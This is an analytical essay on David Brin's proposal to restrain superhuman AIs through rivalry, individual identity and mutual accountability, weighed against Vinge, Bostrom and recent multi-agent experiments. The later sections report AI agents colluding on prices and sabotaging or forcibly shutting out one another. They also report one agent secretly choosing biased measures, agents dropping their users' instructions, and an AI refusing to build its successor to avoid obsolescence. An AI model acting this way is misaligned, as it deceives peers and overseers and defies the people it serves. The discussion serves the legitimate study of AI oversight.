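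In 2009 Brin gave a practical reason for keeping such a mind varied. He was defending "uplift", the raising of animals such as dolphins and chimpanzees to something like human intelligence, and suggested that Mother Gaia would do well to have several caretaker species as her frontal lobes. New kinds of mind might notice false assumptions that humans miss. This is a stronger argument than a preference for variety, because a mind that has absorbed all its critics has nobody left to correct it. It also anticipates his later call for individuated AI, meaning AIs with distinct and lasting identities.

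A novel can depict this arrangement without showing that it would last. Brin's complaint about the merged mind also combines two worries, that it would think only one thought at a time and that people would vanish into it. Vinge's 1998 reply to Hanson helps separate them. Vinge imagined a superhuman creature whose conscious part was not much deeper than a person's, but which drew on an internal society of simpler agents far more complicated than the one in a human mind. Such a creature would do many things at once, and none of its parts need be a person. So even a planetary mind with many thoughts would preserve the individual only if its members could disagree with it, and probably only if they could also leave.

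Staying separate might not preserve the individual either. Vinge could imagine living for a thousand years, or even ten thousand, but he thought to live for a million or a billion he would have to become "something greater, ultimately something much, much greater". He noted, without objecting, that the goal was not quite what it had once seemed.

Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines, but he does not say that they must fuse into one another. He expects the nonbiological part of people's intelligence to predominate by the 2030s, and he also expects brains to communicate directly over the internet. Brin's objection to the single mind therefore applies directly to Teilhard and Tipler, but it would apply to Kurzweil only if those connections became so close that nobody could say where one person ended.

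### "So you want to make gods"

Brin took some of these concerns to the enthusiasts in October 2011, in a talk at the Singularity Summit in New York titled "So you want to make gods. Now why should that bother anybody?" Announcing the talk in *Re-Evaluating All We Know?*, Brin (2011) wrote that problem-solving zeal might "save humanity and light up the galaxy", but that talk of "tech-transcendence" worried some people even as it inspired others. He listed Kurzweil and Thiel among his fellow speakers.

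The blogger Rick Searle had hoped Brin would warn against religious language and was disappointed. Searle's 2013 essay *The Dangers of Religious Rhetoric to the Trans-humanist Project*, on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, reports that Brin addressed the audience as "would be god-makers" and urged them to learn the Bible well enough to argue from it. Brin suggested that Adam's naming of the animals could show that humans are co-creators with God. In the stories of Eden and Babel, God remarks on how much humans might become or do. Brin took this to mean that the argument with believers is no longer about whether people can gain such powers, but about when they should.

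Searle objected that Catholics, Anglicans and many Orthodox Christians do not read Genesis literally, so quoting it to them would achieve little. He added that sharing a scripture did not stop Protestants and Catholics from killing one another for centuries, and that fundamentalists might be enraged to see strangers borrow theirs. He also disputed Brin's picture of science as the ally of democracy against oligarchs, pointing out that Galileo first named Jupiter's moons after his patrons, the Medici. He advised transhumanists, who want to enhance human abilities through technology, to drop the talk of gods and immortality. He thought almost everyone would agree with them if they asked only for longer healthy lives and more intelligence to solve society's problems.

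Brin replied in the comments that Searle had invented a "strawman" and that he agreed with most of the positions Searle accused him of rejecting, though he didn't say which ones. Searle's criticism still holds on one narrow point. Brin's title suggests that he understood why the language might give offence, but the advice Searle reports would have taught the audience to defend that language.

Brin has kept using the language of godhood. In 1998 he pictured descendants "living almost like gods", with near immortality. IEET's *What's next* (2014), a summary by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies of a talk he gave in San Diego, reports that he spoke of humanity becoming "godlike" and warned that its humility suffers as it does so. He usually means something fairly modest by the word. In the 1999 essay he says people already have powers that their ancestors thought divine, and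 take little notice because "nobody respects a gift if everybody has it". Such powers come gradually and belong to everyone, and people go on complaining about new problems. This hope involves no escape from society and no merging of minds, so two of Brin's three complaints largely don't apply to it.

The complaint about wishful belief applies more to Brin than to Vinge, because Brin gave the awfulness of the alternative as a reason to believe. Vinge treated his own longing for a singularity as a reason to check his conclusions.

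## Could rivalry and accountability restrain minds smarter than ours?

Brin proposes many separate superhuman minds that keep one another honest, as an alternative to a merged mind. The idea rests on a premise from his 1998 comment on Vinge, that science, justice, democracy and free markets, which he counts among civilization's greatest innovations, all depend on mutual accountability, and that accountability needs open flows of information. Under what he calls reciprocal accountability, rivals can see, criticise and penalise one another's wrongdoing, so nobody is beyond challenge.

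Brin relies on rivals because he thinks minds are bad at finding their own mistakes. In a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's blog post *Mind Children*, he writes that everyone, including leaders, is deluded, and that no method a mind applies to itself has ever cured this. He expects artificial minds to have their own biases, so if he is right, they would still need critics however intelligent they became.

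### From courts and markets to AI

Brin applies this premise to AI in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, an essay from about 2017. He first explains why he expects other controls to fail. Priests and philosophers preached good behaviour for thousands of years with little effect on the worst tyrants. Rules built into a machine would do no better, because a clever enough AI would reinterpret them as a lawyer does. He also doubts that governments and companies will accept strict regulation unless a trauma forces them to.

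His own proposal has five parts:

1. Build many AIs, of different types and designs.
2. Keep them independent of one another and roughly equal, so that none can overpower the rest.
3. Give each of them a reason to stop any other from seizing control.
4. Have them compete openly and under fair rules, as people do in markets, democracy, science, courts and sports.
5. Let humans ally themselves with some of the AIs and so tip the balance between rivals.

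Brin admits that this would be "a difficult situation to set up". He cites the checks and balances of the American constitution and the competition that limits monopoly as precedents, and says both have worked only imperfectly.

In these precedents, sports have referees, courts have judges and markets have regulators, and the losers usually accept a ruling because the state behind it is stronger than they are. Brin calls for "regulated" competition, but he doesn't say who could regulate AIs smarter than any human official. An AI strong enough to enforce the rules on all the others might become the master he fears.

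Even so, the proposal differs from putting one benevolent superintelligence in charge, because nobody could correct that superintelligence if its judgment went wrong. The proposal also differs from Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines. Brin does not object to enhancing human brains, but his scheme is supposed to protect unenhanced people too, much as a good lawyer protects a client who knows no law.

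Brin (2026) made the same case in January, in an essay on how societies can adapt to AI. He wrote that lawyers, businesses, philosophers and scientists already restrain one another through competition, and that synthetic beings could do the same. He called this "really the only method that ever tamed human predators". That seems too strong by his own account, since in the same essay he counts child-rearing among the tools that built a better civilization.

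### Why each AI needs an identity

Brin wants AIs to be separate, identifiable individuals, because a penalty has to fall on whoever did wrong and a reputation is worth protecting only if it stays with its owner. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he proposed that each AI have a true name, a registration ID and a physical home, and earn rewards for denouncing peers that misbehave. According to Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), a summary of an interview about *AIlien Minds*, he now wants a unique digital licence for every agent (an AI that acts on its own). He also wants "white hat" AIs to fight predatory ones on people's behalf.

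The book makes identity central. In *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds. And the winner is*, Brin (2026) posted a summary by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and called it accurate, though he thought it caught only about half of his key points. According to the summary, Brin thinks public discussion of AI is stuck with three pictures: an obedient corporate servant (the "castle"), a shapeless uncontrolled swarm (the "blob") and a single overlord ("Skynet", after the *Terminator* films). His fourth option is separate, accountable AIs. He compares their identities to the membranes that let living cells exist as individuals, and argues that an ecosystem collapses when one organism monopolises it.

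The book also proposes "disputation arenas", which are formal contests modelled on courtrooms, scientific peer review and markets. Opponents would test AI systems and proposals for governing AI. A contest could end in a clear victory, a compromise or a useful stalemate.

In the comments under that post, a reader described a system in which agents bid for tasks, build reputations and leave a record of every step. Brin replied that it still needed incentives for accountability, and that four billion years of evolution show such incentives work only on individuals. Vinge had drawn a different lesson from evolution in a 1996 essay attached to his replies to the 1998 commentators. He pointed out that bacteria of very different types exchange genes, so widely that the boundaries between their species almost disappear. He thought minds after the singularity might resemble them. Billions of linked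 minds would merge to work on one problem and split up for the next, and their identities would change constantly.

Vinge's picture is a serious problem for a scheme built on reputation, though Brin could answer that each bacterium still has its membrane. If a mind cheats and a day later has become part of three other minds, it's hard to say which of them should be penalized. Software can also be copied, and a penalty on one copy may not affect the others. A registered physical home might settle which copy is answerable, but the licence would have force only if banks, websites and other AIs refused to deal with unlicensed agents.

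### When reporting a cheat pays

Identities make penalties possible, but an AI still needs a reason to report cheating. Suppose an AI sees a rival cheating (the example and its figures are invented for this reference). It gains 3 if it reports the rival. If it keeps quiet, it gets a share of the proceeds worth 10 if nobody finds out, and loses 6 if somebody does.

| Chance of detection | Average value of silence | Value of reporting | Better choice |
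|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 | 3 | Report |
| 30% | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 6 = 5.2 | 3 | Collude |

The two choices are equally good when the chance of detection is about 44%. The AI's character is the same in both rows, and only the odds of getting caught have changed.

Suppose the 30% comes from a single watcher. A second, equally good and fully independent watcher raises the chance that at least one notices to 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). Silence is then worth about 1.8, so the AI reports. If the second watcher is a copy of the first and misses the same things, the chance stays at 30% and the AI colludes. The scheme therefore needs several watchers, and their independence matters as much as their number.

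A larger reward for reporting would also work, but it would make false accusations more tempting. Conspirators can buy off witnesses, but each one wants a share and might talk. Brin relies on this in an interview with Gizmodo, where he argues that conspiracies will have to stay small if the public can watch the powerful and protects whistleblowers.

Each watcher also has to decide whether to report, based on what it expects the others to do. Staying silent is dangerous if it thinks the others will speak up, but safe and profitable if it thinks they have all joined in. The same AIs under the same rules could settle into either reporting or silence, so much depends on how the system starts.

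### Collusion without a conspiracy

AI agents have already colluded in experiments. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold goods bought at the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by using the public board that listed them.

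This result is awkward for Brin because he treats openness as the remedy. Open prices let customers compare sellers, but they also show each seller immediately when a rival has cut its price. Openness restrains a group only when somebody outside it can see what it is doing and has the power to object.

AIs meant to check one another may also lack independence. Anthropic found that agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of a shared project the same name. The researchers expect more variety in the real world, where agents will have different histories and different makers. Still, a thousand agents built on one company's model might provide little more oversight than one, a problem Brin anticipates in his call for a diversity of designs.

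Watchers also need to spot lies well. Anthropic tested this by giving an agent four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. At higher rates, the Mythos 5 model still made about 85% of its decisions correctly, while the weaker Sonnet models fell to 62%. This supports Brin's requirement that the rivals be roughly equal and suggests humans would be poor watchers of minds far smarter than their own.

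*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise reports that behaviour resembling collusion arose fairly often without any instruction to collude, and that safeguards on individual agents could not prevent it on their own. The second finding gives some support to Brin's long-held view that good behaviour depends more on the structure around a mind than on the rules inside it.

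Brin (2026) concedes the main point in *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion*, a post from August, where he says that agents can collaborate when they share an external goal, such as prey that all of them can attack. He goes further on his website for *AIlien Minds*, complaining that synthetic minds "collude and manipulate for advantage" once they can act for themselves. He offers this as a reason not to rely on teaching them ethics, but it is just as strong a reason not to rely on them to inform on one another. He proposes changing the incentives so that they gain by informing, which is possible in the worked example. The hardest case is one in which humans are the shared prey, because then none of the AIs would necessarily lose anything by staying quiet.

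### A fast transition or a single winner

Brin's scheme needs rivals of similar strength, and the hard takeoff Vinge expected might not leave any. Suppose a rival is four weeks behind the leading AI. If capability doubles every year, the leader is only about 5% ahead. If it doubles every week, the leader is sixteen times as capable, and the rival can no longer restrain it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, another of the 1998 commentators, suspected that there might not be several independent competing agents after the singularity. He expected the future to depend instead on the values that the creators of the first superintelligence gave it. He thought the superintelligence would have no reason to change those values. Without competing agents, reciprocal accountability could not work, and the ethical programming that Brin distrusts would matter most.

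Brin has two replies, though he wrote neither for Bostrom. One is that AI may need a childhood. He points out that the only intelligence we know of develops over years of interacting with the physical world. If machines need the same, families could foster them in small robot bodies, and they would grow up thinking of themselves as human. He thought this could allow a "soft landing", in which powerful AI arrives without wrecking civilization or putting it under one master. A childhood would slow AI's development considerably, but today's leading models became powerful without one.

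His other reply, which his novel *Existence* calls the "Mauldin Test", is that a truly intelligent machine might refuse to design its successor because it would not want to become obsolete. The idea is appealing because it turns the AI's self-interest against the intelligence explosion. But competition, which Brin claims encourages restraint, seems to discourage it here. An AI that stopped improving would have to worry about a competitor that carried on, much like the states in the arms race that Vinge feared.

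Several companies now have frontier AI models. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. This competition gives Brin's scheme a reasonable start, but it doesn't show that the rivals would stay level if one of them began to improve itself quickly.

### What humans would have to offer

Brin thinks that competing AIs would see some advantage in allying with humans. People might be slow and dull by comparison, but they would have resources and abilities that could decide a close contest. If one AI tricked people, its competitors could warn them. Brin admits that this "sounds iffy" and asks whether anyone can think of another source of leverage.

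The argument works best when the AIs are closely matched, just as a small party can decide who governs when two large ones are level but not when one has a big majority. Humans also need something to offer. For now, people own the power stations and chip factories and make the laws. Once superhuman minds had the separate infrastructure that Vinge expected, an alliance with humans might be of little use to them. The best time to use this leverage is therefore before the AIs can do without us.

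The Foresight Institute post quotes a more basic objection from the futurist Michael Anissimov. He argued that people care about belonging to a society because they evolved in social groups, and that a mind with a different history might not care at all. The post replies that the scheme doesn't depend on gratitude, because the advantages of civilization are so great that joining is the only rational choice. That is a good answer if the mind needs what others produce, but it might reason differently if it could take what it wanted.

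Brin's last resort is to address the AIs directly. He tells them that an open, competitive and fairly honest civilization created them, that no feudal hierarchy ever came close to doing so, and that they should organize themselves the same way if they want to reach "next levels". His history is fair, but a society that was good at inventing AI may not suit AI best afterwards, and an AI content with its position might not care about next levels.

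Even if the AIs took Brin's advice, they might protect only one another. People have built courts and markets for themselves without giving animals much say in them. Vinge noted in his 1996 essay that many people fear the post-human era because they think of how humans treat animals. Brin hopes that open and fair societies leave room for compassion, and he cites Hanson's suggestion that minds that aren't "repulsively evil" may gain more allies. Neither guarantees that AIs would protect humans, and Hanson's point helps humans only if the potential allies care how humans fare.

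### Three agents and one project

In the August post, Brin treats another experiment from the Anthropic study as support for his case. The researchers gave three copies of the same model access to one software project and told each to convert it to a different programming language. None knew about the others at the start. The researchers ran 120 episodes for each model and watched each episode for up to four hours.

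Anthropic calls the result a "turf war". The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another's work while defending their own. Some runs ended when one agent shut the others out by force, and some when all but one gave up. In other runs, the agents worked out that their instructions conflicted, apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to step in.

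Brin said the outcome was no surprise. He argued that without well-defined incentives, agents will evolve through predation as animals did, and that current projects are sure to produce "wolves, and not loyal dogs". Anthropic's researchers had observed that agents lack the norms, reputations and recourse that help people get along, and Brin said he would add "incentives" and "accountability" to that list. The researchers' study does discuss incentives, describing how reputations, courts and peer review change what people gain by misleading one another.

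The experiment supports Brin's warning more than his remedy. The three agents already met several of his conditions, since they were separate, evenly matched and in competition, yet they did a lot of harm. They had no lasting reputation and no court to appeal to, which suggests that rivalry without institutions is destructive. Brin could accept that, since he has always asked for rules as well as rivals, but it means that having more AIs is no protection in itself. To test his proposal, researchers would have to rerun the conflict with lasting identities and real penalties, and see whether the sabotage stopped.

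The models also behaved very differently under identical conditions. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models ended by force or never settled. The difference came from the models themselves, which is hard to reconcile with Brin's low opinion of instilling good behaviour. His own comparison of dogs and wolves also suggests that instilling it can work, since dogs are safer largely because people bred them for temperament.

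Paliskara and colleagues found another drawback of having many agents. They simulated four settings in which several users shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. A designated leader and clear priorities helped when the agents shared a budget. These results support a central authority for everyday coordination, but the experiments did not test an authority that abuses its position, which is what Brin fears most.

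In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents decided on their own to hold a tournament, measure how well the software ran in each language, and let the winner keep the project. This was close to one of Brin's disputation arenas. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language, and was careful to hide this from the others. It won, and the losers accepted the result gracefully and in doing so abandoned their human users' instructions.
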